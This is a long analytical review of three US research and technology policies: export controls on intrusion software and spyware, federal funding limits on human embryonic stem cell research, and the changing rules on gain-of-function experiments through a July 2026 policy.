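The presumption against zero-day products targeted the tools most useful to spyware companies. It would also have affected security testers, who need to know whether a network can withstand an attack that nobody has seen before.

The bureau admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked companies whether it would harm legitimate research, testing or their ability to protect their own networks. It received almost 300 comments. Many commenters argued that the entries covered more than the drafters intended and described the intended items inaccurately. Others objected to the number of licences that ordinary defensive work would require, or warned that the entry on technology could cripple research, and members of Congress also complained.

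Some of the criticism came from people who wanted spyware regulated, rather than from security companies, which had a commercial interest in weaker controls. Privacy International, a campaign group that had pressed for restrictions on surveillance exports, said that the American text lacked "strong and clear protections" for research. The bureau's own description of what the entries covered also suggests that the critics had not misread them.

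### The 2017 exemptions and the 2021 rule

The United States went back to the other Wassenaar members and negotiated changes to the shared text in 2016 and 2017, although it could have written a softer version of the rule for itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) lists the three changes that mattered.

- The entries for equipment and software now refer to "command and control" of intrusion software, where the old text referred to operating it or communicating with it. This describes a spyware operator's console more closely.
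- The controls on technology no longer apply to *vulnerability disclosure* or *cyber incident response*. The first means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. The second means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it.
- Software that only delivers ordinary updates, with the permission of the system's owner or administrator, is exempt.

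The new US rule, issued in October 2021 and effective from March 2022, puts the revised entries into American law but adds a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send the listed items to most of the world without applying for a licence. The exception depends on who receives the item and what they will do with it. It excludes countries under the strictest US controls and government users in a longer list of countries that raise security concerns. It also excludes private users in some of the countries on that list, including China and Russia, unless they are US subsidiaries, banks, insurers or hospitals, or the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

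The remaining limit, which applies everywhere, bars an exporter from using the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with an information system without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator. The 2013 definition did not distinguish between authorised and unauthorised use. Penetration testers have permission, but police who infect a suspect's phone do not, so a spyware company would need a licence even to sell to the police of a friendly country such as France. The bureau later added the same limit to its exception for encryption products, because a seller could otherwise have added encryption to a hacking tool and exported it under that exception's easier terms.

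The rule relies on exporters to judge what their customers intend, and some exporters objected to this. One company warned that people would have to check a foreign researcher's government ties before talking to them, which would discourage cooperation with freelance bug hunters (final rule, Federal Register, 2022). The bureau agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement because a hostile government could otherwise get the tools through an intermediary. Other commenters noted that researchers often share exploits when no particular repair is in progress, and that the definition of vulnerability disclosure doesn't cover this. The bureau replied that much of this sharing was outside the controls anyway and promised guidance. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), a journal article written after the exemptions, found that many difficult problems remained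 in applying export controls to offensive security tools.

### Whether the controls deterred defenders

The best-known claims of harm from these controls are predictions about a US rule that never took effect. The new entries did not apply in the United States between 2013 and 2022, although encryption controls already covered some penetration testing products. The predictions were reasonable given the rule's text, but the burden would have depended on how the bureau handled licence applications. The bureau said it expected to issue broad licences for some users and destinations, but how broad they would have been is unknown.

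Other countries did adopt the 2013 wording, so any harm should have appeared there first. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from running a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers would have exchanged new exploits for prizes, and blamed the difficulty of getting licences in Wassenaar countries. Bromley and Maletta also report signs that some governments use the controls to regulate advanced testing tools and exploits, which the 2017 notes do not explicitly exclude. This may be partly deliberate, since attackers can repurpose such tools. Neither piece of evidence shows how many researchers kept quiet about a flaw because they feared prosecution, and there is no record of the reports they didn't send.

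For the current US rule, the bureau expected 170 extra licence applications a year. At just under half an hour each and $30 an hour, the paperwork would cost $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate. The figure leaves out the time companies spend working out whether they need a licence, which is likely to be the larger cost of a complicated rule. But according to the Federal Register, none of the commenters supplied data or another estimate. The bureau received 12 comments on this rule, compared with almost 300 in 2015. The comment period was somewhat shorter, but a fall that large suggests the exemptions had met most of the original objections.

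### Effects on spyware sales

The list reaches nearly all the known manufacturers. Bromley and Maletta identified 43 companies that make spyware, 25 of them in Israel, Italy and India. Israel isn't a member of the arrangement but applies its dual-use list, as do at least 21 other non-members in one form or another. By their figures, only two of the 43 companies are in a country that uses neither the Wassenaar list nor the EU's version of it, and both are in China. (They warn that they had fewer sources on China and Russia than on Europe and North America.)

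A licence requirement only obliges a company to ask for permission, however, and governments have often granted it. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026), which covers licences from 2018 to 2023, presents evidence that Bulgaria licensed exports of "intrusion software, telecommunication interception systems, or both" to Azerbaijan in 2022, despite the Azerbaijani government's record of spying on critics. The Record reported that the firm involved, Circles, got permission to sell to police and intelligence agencies in ten countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Morocco. Its products tracked phones and intercepted communications, and may have come under a different Wassenaar entry from the one for intrusion software, but the licences are still evidence of how officials treat this kind of application.

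The arrangement gives officials little reason to refuse an export licence for spyware. Its guidelines recommend that members consider human rights when they license conventional weapons, but not when they license dual-use goods, the category that includes spyware. EU law, however, requires a human rights assessment for many of these sales. Since 2021 it has also had a *catch-all* clause, which can require a licence for surveillance tools that are not on any list. Bromley and Maletta knew of no case of a government or company using the clause to require a licence for a particular export.

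The controls also have gaps that sellers can exploit. Bromley and Brockmann (2026), in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, note that the list does not cover products that fall short of its technical description, and they cite reports of companies selling phone-searching tools without a licence for this reason. A customer who uses spyware through a cloud service may never receive a copy of it, and how export law treats this is unsettled. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) identifies another gap in brokers and resellers, whose dealings are hard to trace.

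Bromley and Maletta nonetheless judge that export controls and sanctions together have produced "significant results". Licensing creates a record of who sells what to whom and lets a government block a sale, attach conditions to it, or prosecute a company that doesn't apply. These are real benefits, but they don't show how many sales the controls prevented. The arrangement does not require members to publish their decisions, and few do so for dual-use goods. The European Commission publishes some figures, but too few for Human Rights Watch to tell whether the EU's rules were working. According to Quartz (2026), the Commission told the group that combined data could reveal commercial secrets because so few companies export these products.

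Governments have since turned to other measures. The United States has imposed sanctions on specific spyware manufacturers. Sanctions can quickly follow a case of misuse, and they need no technical definition that might also cover researchers' tools. In 2024 France and Britain started the Pall Mall Process, talks on commercial hacking tools that led to a voluntary code for states the following year. Voluntary guidelines for the industry followed in November 2026, backed by the United States, Britain and France. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that human rights groups said the guidelines fell short.

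## US funding limits on human embryonic stem cell research

The limits on human embryonic stem cell research that the United States announced in August 2001 applied only to federally funded work, whereas export controls apply to a product regardless of who paid to develop it.

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the more than 200 cell types in the body, whereas adult stem cells, such as those in bone marrow, normally produce only the types found in their own tissue. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Biologists wanted to use them to study early development and hoped eventually to grow replacement tissue for patients. To get the cells, a scientist has to destroy an embryo about five days old, usually one left over from fertility treatment. The cells then keep dividing in the laboratory, and all the descendants of one embryo's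 cells make up a *line*. Researchers can share a line for decades without destroying another embryo.

### The moral objection and the cut-off date

People who object to this research hold that an embryo is already a human life and that nobody may end one life to treat another. President George W. Bush held this view, and a later government *Fact Sheet* on his policy repeated his words: "We do not end some lives for the medical benefit of others." On this view, the number of patients who might benefit makes no difference. It also makes no difference that a clinic would otherwise discard the embryo, because doctors may not perform a fatal experiment on a patient who is going to die anyway. Many who hold this view add that the government should not use their taxes to fund such research.

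On 9 August 2001 Bush announced that federal grants could support research on existing stem cell lines, but not the creation of new lines or research on them. Each eligible line had to come from an embryo left over from fertility treatment, whose donors had consented without payment. The policy did not limit private, state or local funding. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) explained that for the existing lines "the life and death decision has already been made".

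The cut-off date was meant to remove an incentive to destroy embryos. If grants had covered every stem cell line, anyone who destroyed an embryo to make a new line could have expected federally funded scientists to use it. The cut-off removed that expectation by making later lines ineligible for grants. The date a line was created is also easy to check, which makes it a convenient proxy for whether public money encouraged the destruction of an embryo.

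Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, described the principle as "no taxpayer funding for embryo destruction" and said it did not depend on the number of stem cell lines. The policy fitted that aim closely, but private laboratories could still destroy embryos. Some opponents of the research were dismayed that Bush had allowed grants for work on any of these cells.

### The first federal money for the field

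The Dickey-Wicker amendment, which Congress first passed in the mid-1990s and has renewed in its annual spending bills since, already barred federal funding for research in which scientists create or destroy human embryos. Thomson had therefore used money from Geron, a biotechnology company. In 1999 the health department's chief lawyer, Harriet Rabb, concluded that stem cells are not embryos, so the government could fund research on lines created with private money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) published guidelines on that basis in August 2000 and invited applications. California Healthline's *Bush OKs Partial Federal Funding for Stem Cell Research* recounts that Bush put the plan on hold soon after taking office. The agency had not yet made any grants.

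Bush's policy was therefore both a restriction and the first federal funding the field ever received. Scientists, who had no grants before 2001, gained support for work on the older lines but lost the federal support that the 2000 guidelines would have allowed for every line created after the cut-off. Harold Varmus, who had helped draft federal guidelines for the research as director of the NIH, compared the policy with a complete bar on funding. California Healthline's *Scientists 'Divided' Over Bush Decision* quotes him as saying that scientists were "in a more fortunate place than we might have been".

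The Clinton administration's 2000 guidelines are the better baseline for judging the effect of the cut-off date, because they would have provided the same kind of funding without one. Bush's decision as a whole is more fairly compared with what he might realistically have done instead, and he was unlikely to adopt those guidelines unchanged. People on both sides often ignored this difference. The President's Council on Bioethics' *Monitoring Stem Cell Research* (2004) said that both critics and supporters had misunderstood the policy since Bush announced it. According to BioEdge's *Outgoing Council members defend Bush's record*, ten of that council's members later objected when President Obama described the policy as a ban on federal funding.

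The new funding turned out to be less useful than it appeared. Bush (2001), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, spoke of "more than 60 genetically diverse stem cell lines", and NIH (2001) used the same figure when it welcomed the decision. Only about 21 lines became available to researchers. Many of the rest failed to grow or never left the laboratories that owned them. Most of the eligible lines had been grown on a layer of mouse cells, which contaminated them and made them less suitable for treating patients. Varmus thought that even 100 good lines would probably be too few, because patients' immune systems would reject tissue that didn't match their own.

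### Separate laboratories for private money

Under the policy, scientists could still study new lines with donors' money, but most American biologists also depended on federal grants. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) report in *Growing Stem Cells* that a scientist with both kinds of funding had to set up two physically and organisationally separate laboratories. The scientist could not, for example, simply use a freezer or a technician paid for by an NIH grant to work on a new line as well.

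A legal project that cost taxpayers nothing could therefore require a second set of equipment, staff and accounts. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who studied how embryonic stem cells become brain cells, complained that this took time and diverted resources from other work. "I would say that I'm limiting my effort in this field," he told Wilkie in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

The policy's purpose required some separation between federally funded and excluded research, since shared equipment would have let federal money subsidise the excluded work. Universities also had a reason to separate more than necessary, because a mistake could put their other federal grants at risk. A company with no federal grants had none of these problems, and a rich university could pay for the duplication. The policy most affected scientists who relied on the NIH for nearly all their funding.

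### How far US research fell behind

Furman and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure the loss. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from an NIH report of June 2001 and counted the papers that cited them up to 2007, as a measure of how much research built on those discoveries. They classed a paper as American if its corresponding author had a US address.

The comparison group was 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off individual genes. It was a good match because scientists in the United States had pioneered the method at about the same time as human embryonic stem cell research, biologists considered it similarly important, and no new policy affected it. Its techniques were also different enough that a stem cell researcher could not easily switch to it.

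The difference-in-differences design compared American with foreign citations in each field to account for changes that affected American research in general, such as the spread of research to Asia or the aftermath of the September 2001 attacks. The yearly estimates show American follow-on research as a percentage of the level expected from foreign stem cell research and the comparison field.

| Year | US research as a share of the implied level | Statistically distinguishable from 100%? |
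|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 85% | No |
| 1999 | 64% | Only weakly |
| 2000 | 89% | No |
| 2001 | 49% | Yes |
| 2002 | 42% | Yes |
| 2003 | 40% | Yes |
| 2004 | 67% | Yes |
| 2005 | 74% | Yes |
| 2006 | 66% | Yes |
| 2007 | 79% | No |

Furman and colleagues summarise the shortfall after the policy as 35 to 40%, with most of it between 2001 and 2003.

The cut-off date can explain very little of the 2001 figure, because Bush announced the policy in August and Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. They attribute the early decline to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when scientists who had been expecting NIH money no longer knew whether it would come. They accept that this uncertainty, rather than the policy itself, may also have discouraged research in the following years. The low estimate for 1999 is another reason for caution, because it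 is close to the 2006 figure even though the policy did not yet exist. The yearly estimates are based on 16 papers, so they are bound to fluctuate.

The estimated loss also depends on the comparison field. Furman and colleagues repeated the analysis, comparing the stem cell papers first with articles published next to them in the same journals and then with research on adult and animal stem cells.

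| Comparison | US shortfall, 2002–2003 | US shortfall, 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | 59% | 29% |
| Neighbouring articles in the same journals | 46% | 23% |
| Adult and animal stem cells | 36% | None |

They distrust the last comparison because scientists who gave up on human embryonic cells could easily have moved to mouse or adult cells. But that would have raised American output in the comparison field and made the shortfall look larger, and the estimate is smaller. American research on the other stem cells must also have declined relative to RNA interference. The dispute may have made scientists wary of all stem cell research, in which case the 36% is too low. Or the United States may have been falling behind in stem cell research for unrelated reasons, in which case the 59% is too high. All three comparisons show a substantial shortfall in 2002 and 2003, so a real loss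 in those years is likely, though its size is uncertain.

Output at the 25 leading American universities averaged about 33% below the expected level but recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006, and several of its scientists ran separate laboratories for the excluded work. Other American institutions had an average shortfall of 46% and recovered only in part. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while the number with only American authors fell much further.

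### Where the research moved

A later study appears to contradict these results. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found that the funding limits had no significant overall effect on American research. Scientists in the United States contributed to 34% of these papers, compared with 34% of papers on RNA interference and about 30% of those on other stem cell research.

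Most of the disagreement comes from the years covered. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so a total up to 2010 consists almost entirely of work from the recovery. Vakili and colleagues do mention an early lag. Equal shares are also weaker evidence than they look, because under a different policy the United States might have led in embryonic cells by more than in other fields. The count also credits a joint paper to every country involved, and almost 30% of the American papers had foreign co-authors. If an American responded to the policy by leaving part of a project to a colleague in Israel, the paper still counted in full for the United States.

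The study is more informative about where the work went. Vakili and colleagues divided other countries into those with flexible rules on embryonic stem cells, such as Britain, Israel and South Korea, and those with legal or cultural constraints, such as Germany and Japan. American specialists in these cells worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, while the ratio in the comparison fields was 1.5.

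The constrained countries also show that a funding condition is much milder than a legal restriction. They produced 28% of other stem cell research between 1999 and 2010 but only 11% of the research on human embryonic cells. The United States had no such gap over the decade, although its size and wealth probably gave it an advantage that a smaller country would lack.

The policy had a clearer effect on the creation of new lines, the work it targeted most directly. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, who found that this work fell by about 6% in the United States relative to other American research on the cells. It made up less than a tenth of the field, so the drop barely shows in the totals. In the flexible countries, this work grew. The policy kept federal money out of it, as Bush intended, but scientists in other countries probably used embryos in place of some of those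 that American scientists did not use.

### State money and reprogrammed cells

Defenders of the policy could point out that other funders stepped in. California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, and several other states set up smaller programmes. Vakili and colleagues put state support at $250 million in 2007, while the NIH spent about $88 million on human embryonic stem cells in the 2008 financial year.

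State money cannot explain the start of the recovery, however. New Jersey was the first state to pay for research projects, in December 2005, and by 2007 scientists had received only a limited part of the grant money the states had approved. Private donations and foreign partners are better explanations for the improvement in 2004. State funding made more difference later, but only for scientists in states that had a programme. From about 2007, publications rose steeply in the five states that had started funding early and declined in the states that never did. California alone accounted for 30% of the American papers.

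Publication counts also understate the cost of the funding limits. When a donor or a state pays for a second laboratory, publications recover, but the money could have paid for more research. The field's continued growth is likewise weak evidence that the limits did little harm, since the field might have grown faster without them.

Another reply is that scientists found an alternative. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto reprogrammed ordinary mouse cells to behave like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 both his group and Thomson's did the same with human cells. These *induced pluripotent stem cells* require no embryo and can be made from the patient's own cells. The restriction hindered research much less from then on, but the discovery came too late to help with the shortfall of 2001 to 2003. The restriction may have encouraged the discovery, as some people claim, but the researchers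 relied on earlier work with embryonic cells, which had shown how to grow and recognise cells of this kind.

Christopher Scott, Jennifer McCormick and Jason Owen-Smith reported in 2009 that scientists relied heavily on two of Thomson's original lines, H1 and H9. The policy encouraged this, since both were eligible for grants and most newer lines were not. But some concentration would have happened anyway, because scientists like to use lines that others have already studied so they can compare results. When research relies on so few lines, a finding may reflect a peculiarity of one embryo.

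The effect on companies is harder to establish. Firms without federal grants could use any line, so the policy affected them mainly through the university research they drew on. In October 2010 Geron began the first clinical trial of a treatment made from human embryonic stem cells, for spinal cord injuries. It used H1, one of the old lines, so their contamination had evidently not ruled out every medical use. Geron gave up the programme a year later to save money. Treatments for type 1 diabetes and Parkinson's disease have since reached late-stage trials in the United States (Progress Educational Trust, *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*, 2026). Nobody can tell from this record whether they would have reached that stage sooner under another policy, and Vakili and colleagues left patents and drug development to later research.

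### The 2009 reversal and *Sherley v. Sebelius*

Obama ended the cut-off date in March 2009. NIH guidelines issued that July allowed grants for research on a line of any age if the embryo was left over from fertility treatment and the donors had properly consented. The agency approved the first lines in December. The Dickey-Wicker amendment still barred federal money from paying for the creation of a line.

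James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, two scientists who worked with adult stem cells, challenged the guidelines in court. They argued that the amendment forbade the grants and that the two of them would face more competition for NIH money. In August 2010 Judge Royce Lamberth issued an injunction that stopped the funding. He reasoned that research on the cells could not be separated from the destruction of the embryo they came from, which would also have made the grants under Bush illegal.

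An appeals court suspended the injunction after about two and a half weeks and overturned it in April 2011. The majority found the word "research" in the amendment ambiguous and thought the NIH could reasonably apply it to each project separately. Under that reading, a scientist who used an existing line was not doing research that destroyed an embryo. Lamberth then ruled for the government, and the case ended in January 2013 when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

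Aaron Levine, a policy researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, surveyed several hundred American stem cell scientists in November 2010, when grants had resumed but the appeal was still undecided. According to Cell Press's *Ongoing policy uncertainty is detrimental for stem cell scientists* (2011), the respondents reported delays in starting projects and hiring staff, and difficulties with collaborations. More of them said that the continuing uncertainty had substantially affected their plans than said the same of the temporary stop in funding.

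Some scientists who worked only with less contentious cells also reported harm, though less often than those who used embryonic cells. This is direct evidence of spillover, because no version of the rule restricted their work. One likely reason is that many laboratories used several kinds of stem cell together, so a threat to one project could delay hiring for another. The survey has the same weakness as Kempner's, because scientists with an interest in the outcome were describing their own losses. But it supports the explanation that Furman and colleagues gave for the decline in 2001, when the rules were also in doubt.

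### The 2026 pause

The 2009 guidelines lasted through 2025 without a new cut-off. On 23 January 2026, NIH stopped reviewing new lines while it considered whether researchers still needed them. NIH (2026) said that researchers could keep using the 503 lines it had already approved, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to diseases. The agency gave scientific reasons for the pause, saying that laboratories were submitting fewer lines, that it had last approved one in December 2023, and that its spending on embryonic cells had levelled off since 2019 while spending on reprogrammed cells kept rising.

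Like Bush's policy, the pause allows grants for research on existing lines but not on later ones. The immediate loss is likely to be far smaller, because scientists have 503 lines instead of 21 and can use reprogrammed cells, which did not exist in 2001, as a substitute. But falling demand is an odd reason for a pause, since an agency that receives few applications saves little by not reviewing them. The International Society for Stem Cell Research replied that reprogrammed cells cannot fully replace embryonic ones and that future lines could fill gaps in the existing collection. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology also asked the agency to lift the pause (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*).

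Some groups still object on moral grounds. The National Catholic Bioethics Center (2026) and three other Catholic organisations based their comments to the agency on human dignity. The stem cell society argued that new limits "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", because federal money already cannot be used to create lines. That argument does not address the reasoning behind the 2001 cut-off, which was that grants for research on new lines give other people a reason to create them. This incentive is probably weak today, because so few new lines reach the agency. Some opponents would still object to paying for the research even if it had no effect on the number of embryos destroyed.

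## US rules on gain-of-function research

Since 2012 the US government has repeatedly rewritten its rules on experiments that could make microbes more dangerous. Most of these rules, like the limits on stem cell research, are conditions on federal grants, so they don't cover privately funded laboratories, where an accident would be just as dangerous. They still cover much of the field because NIH is the main funder of American biomedical research.

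### A common method and a few dangerous experiments

Taken literally, "gain of function" describes a large part of modern biology. In an FAQ, the U.S. government (2014) defined it as "any modification of a biological agent that confers new or enhanced activity". That includes altering a bacterium to produce human insulin, adapting a flu virus to grow well in the eggs used to make vaccines, and adapting human viruses to infect mice so that virologists can test treatments on the animals.

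The controversy concerns a much smaller group of experiments, which might produce a microbe that spreads easily among people and kills many of them. It began in 2011 with H5N1, a bird flu virus. About half of the people with confirmed infections had died, but the virus rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread that way. They used ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do, and each group produced an altered virus that spread between the animals through the air. According to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, the results prompted a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research.

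The experiments showed that a poultry virus needed only a few mutations to spread through the air, at least between ferrets. Supporters argued that health officials could now watch for those mutations in wild birds and prepare vaccines. The ferrets that caught the altered viruses through the air survived, so the viruses were probably less deadly than many people feared. Critics replied that an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic, and that the published methods could help someone start one deliberately. Most of the people at risk would live far from the laboratory and would have had no say in whether the experiment was run.

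Estimates of the danger differ enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby calculated that a year of such work in one high-containment laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. An accident in any given year is very unlikely, but a pandemic could kill so many people that the average is still high. Fouchier put the risk at less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby based their estimate on past infections in ordinary laboratories, while Fouchier assumed that his own laboratory's extra precautions greatly reduced the risk. Even if Fouchier was right about his own laboratory, the government's rules had to cover all the others too.

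### The 2014 funding pause

The government first responded in March 2012 with a policy on "dual use research of concern". It listed 15 pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, and seven results, such as making a microbe more transmissible or resistant to treatment. A project needed a special review only if it involved something from each list. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) reported that reviewers could require a plan to reduce the risks and that, if milder measures were inadequate, the government could classify the research or stop funding it. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* describes a companion policy of September 2014, which required scientists working with the 15 agents to alert their universities to potential problems.

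A month later, on 17 October 2014, the U.S. government (2014) went further and stopped new funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to give influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause MERS and SARS, "enhanced pathogenicity and/or transmissibility in mammals via the respiratory route". Officials chose these viruses because they spread through the air and could cause pandemics. The decision followed recent accidents in which federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1. These accidents did not involve gain-of-function experiments, but they weakened confidence that even good laboratories could contain dangerous microbes.

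The pause did not cover computer models or experiments on isolated genes. It also exempted tests of natural viruses and flu surveillance, unless the work was expected to make a virus more dangerous. An agency head could make an exception for research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

The wording was still broader than its purpose required. It covered every flu virus, including mild ones, and it referred to mammals rather than people. A scientist who adapted MERS to make mice ill for a vaccine test could therefore fall under the pause, even if the change made the virus no more dangerous to humans.

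NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected and wrote to the scientists in charge. Francis Collins, then the agency's director, later said that the pause had initially halted 21 projects and that NIH had made exceptions for ten of them. The government required work under its contracts to stop but only asked scientists with existing grants to pause. It expected the pause to end within a year, but it lasted more than three. When the pause ended, Discover reported that some of the proposed research was already out of date.

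The pause also missed work that its critics considered a prime target. In 2016 the EcoHealth Alliance, an American research group with an NIH grant, reported that its partners in Wuhan had combined parts of different SARS-like bat viruses. It proposed testing whether the new viruses could infect cells and animals. According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, NIH managers flagged the proposal but a committee of the agency's scientists let it proceed. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group, but the decision illustrates a real weakness in the words "reasonably anticipated". Officials had to predict the result of an experiment that scientists wanted to run because they didn't know the result. (The bat viruses in this work were only distant relatives of the one that causes COVID-19, and scientists and intelligence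 agencies still disagree about whether that pandemic began in a laboratory.)

### The 2017 framework and the few projects it reviewed

During the pause, a federal panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), considered what should replace it. NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) drew on a study of risks and benefits that NIH had commissioned from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis, which concluded that a few projects might be clearly necessary or clearly too dangerous, but most would fall in between.

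In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a new framework that applied to any pathogen, not just three kinds of virus, but set a high threshold for review. A department panel had to review a project if scientists expected it to create a pathogen that was "likely highly transmissible and likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread" among people, and also "likely highly virulent". The pathogen had to be enhanced, so viruses collected from nature did not count. The framework also exempted changes made during surveillance or vaccine production, such as breeding a strain that grows quickly. Klotz and Koblentz, two members of an arms control group, thought its principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

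Critics mainly object that the panel had almost nothing to review. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, writes that it considered only "a handful" of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. But very few experiments could create a pandemic virus, and a well-drawn rule would leave nearly all other researchers alone, so a low number of reviews is not in itself a failure.

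But the number of reviews would also be low if dangerous projects never reached the panel, and there are reasons to suspect this. NIH decided which of its own grants to refer, and according to Britschgi it never referred the Wuhan experiments. An agency that has already judged a project worth funding has little incentive to look for reasons to delay it, and outsiders could not easily check NIH's decisions. The small number of reviews is therefore weak evidence about the definition, but stronger evidence that the funder should not apply it alone.

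### The 2024 policy

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a policy to replace the 2012, 2014 and 2017 rules. It covered two categories of research. For the first, "dual use research of concern", it expanded the old list of 15 agents to include, according to NIH, every select agent, every microbe in Risk Group 4 (the most dangerous laboratory class) and most of those in Risk Group 3. The second, research on "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", would also need review by the funding department.

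Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the rules covered more experiments than before but were narrower than a 2023 proposal that had alarmed many scientists. They satisfied some people who wanted tighter controls. Lipsitch told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he would give the policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. Funding agencies would still decide which projects needed the extra review.

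The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order calling for a different one, so there is little evidence of how the 2024 policy would have worked.

### The May 2025 order and the disputed list

Executive Order 14292 defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" as research on an infectious agent or toxin "enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". The research also had to be capable of producing "significant societal consequences" and had to "seek or achieve" at least one of seven outcomes. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) lists them:

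- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect
- making it more stable, transmissible or easy to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

These outcomes come almost word for word from the 2012 policy, which had applied them to only 15 agents. The order applied them to every infectious agent and toxin. It also dropped a phrase that had exempted research on immunity that had a clinical or agricultural justification. Much ordinary bacteriology produces at least one of the seven outcomes, so the order's scope depended heavily on how officials interpreted "significant societal consequences".

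NIH stopped accepting applications for such research two days after the order. On 18 June it announced that it would end funding for foreign projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend funding for the rest until a new policy was in place. Scientists had until 30 June to check their own projects. Unlike during the 2014 pause, NIH would not consider requests for exceptions.

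Staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that funds most of this work, listed projects that might qualify and then removed those they judged safe. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to restore the full list. In a statement that OncoDaily reposted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said the staff had "inappropriately" decided which projects were dangerous. The agency wanted all potentially covered projects paused until each case could be decided under the forthcoming White House policy.

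The resulting list was far longer than in 2014. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis (TB) and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them for TB. A letter from Memoli identified another 172 for possible suspension. The group also cited a Washington Post report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen TB studies that NIH reviewers considered safe. If these counts are right, the staff's shorter list already included about ten TB projects, so his additions don't explain all of the over-inclusion.

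Some of the strongest critics of gain-of-function research also disliked the list. Britschgi reports that they objected to suspensions of work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, while almost no virus research was listed. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has campaigned for tighter rules, said that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu should have been included. He accused the officials in charge of virology grants of ignoring the order. That is his interpretation of their motives, but the list was both too broad and too narrow for a rule intended to prevent pandemics.

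NIH's approach would have been easier to defend if the pause had been short. When a mistake could start a pandemic, it can make sense to stop every doubtful project for a few weeks while experts examine them. But the order set a deadline of 2 September 2025 for a new policy, and the government missed it by almost eleven months.

### The policy of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the White House released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Earlier rules had paused such work or required a review, but this policy bans federal funding for it.

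The policy keeps the seven outcomes and extends them. The outcome about susceptibility now covers animals and plants as well as people. The ban covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". These consequences include a surge in hospital admissions, trade losses in agriculture and harm to the environment. The definition drops the order's separate requirement that the research enhance pathogenicity or transmissibility. A "biological agent" can be any microbe that harms a living thing or spoils food or equipment, so research on a fungus that rots fruit could be covered if the consequences were serious enough.

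Research that "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes falls into a category called potential dangerous gain-of-function research. It can receive federal money, but only after several steps:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project falls under either definition. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the university make an initial assessment of risks and benefits.
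2. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it stays outside the ban.
3. A single board for the whole government reviews these documents, if possible within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
4. The agency decides whether to fund the project, and the university committee checks the work at least once a year.

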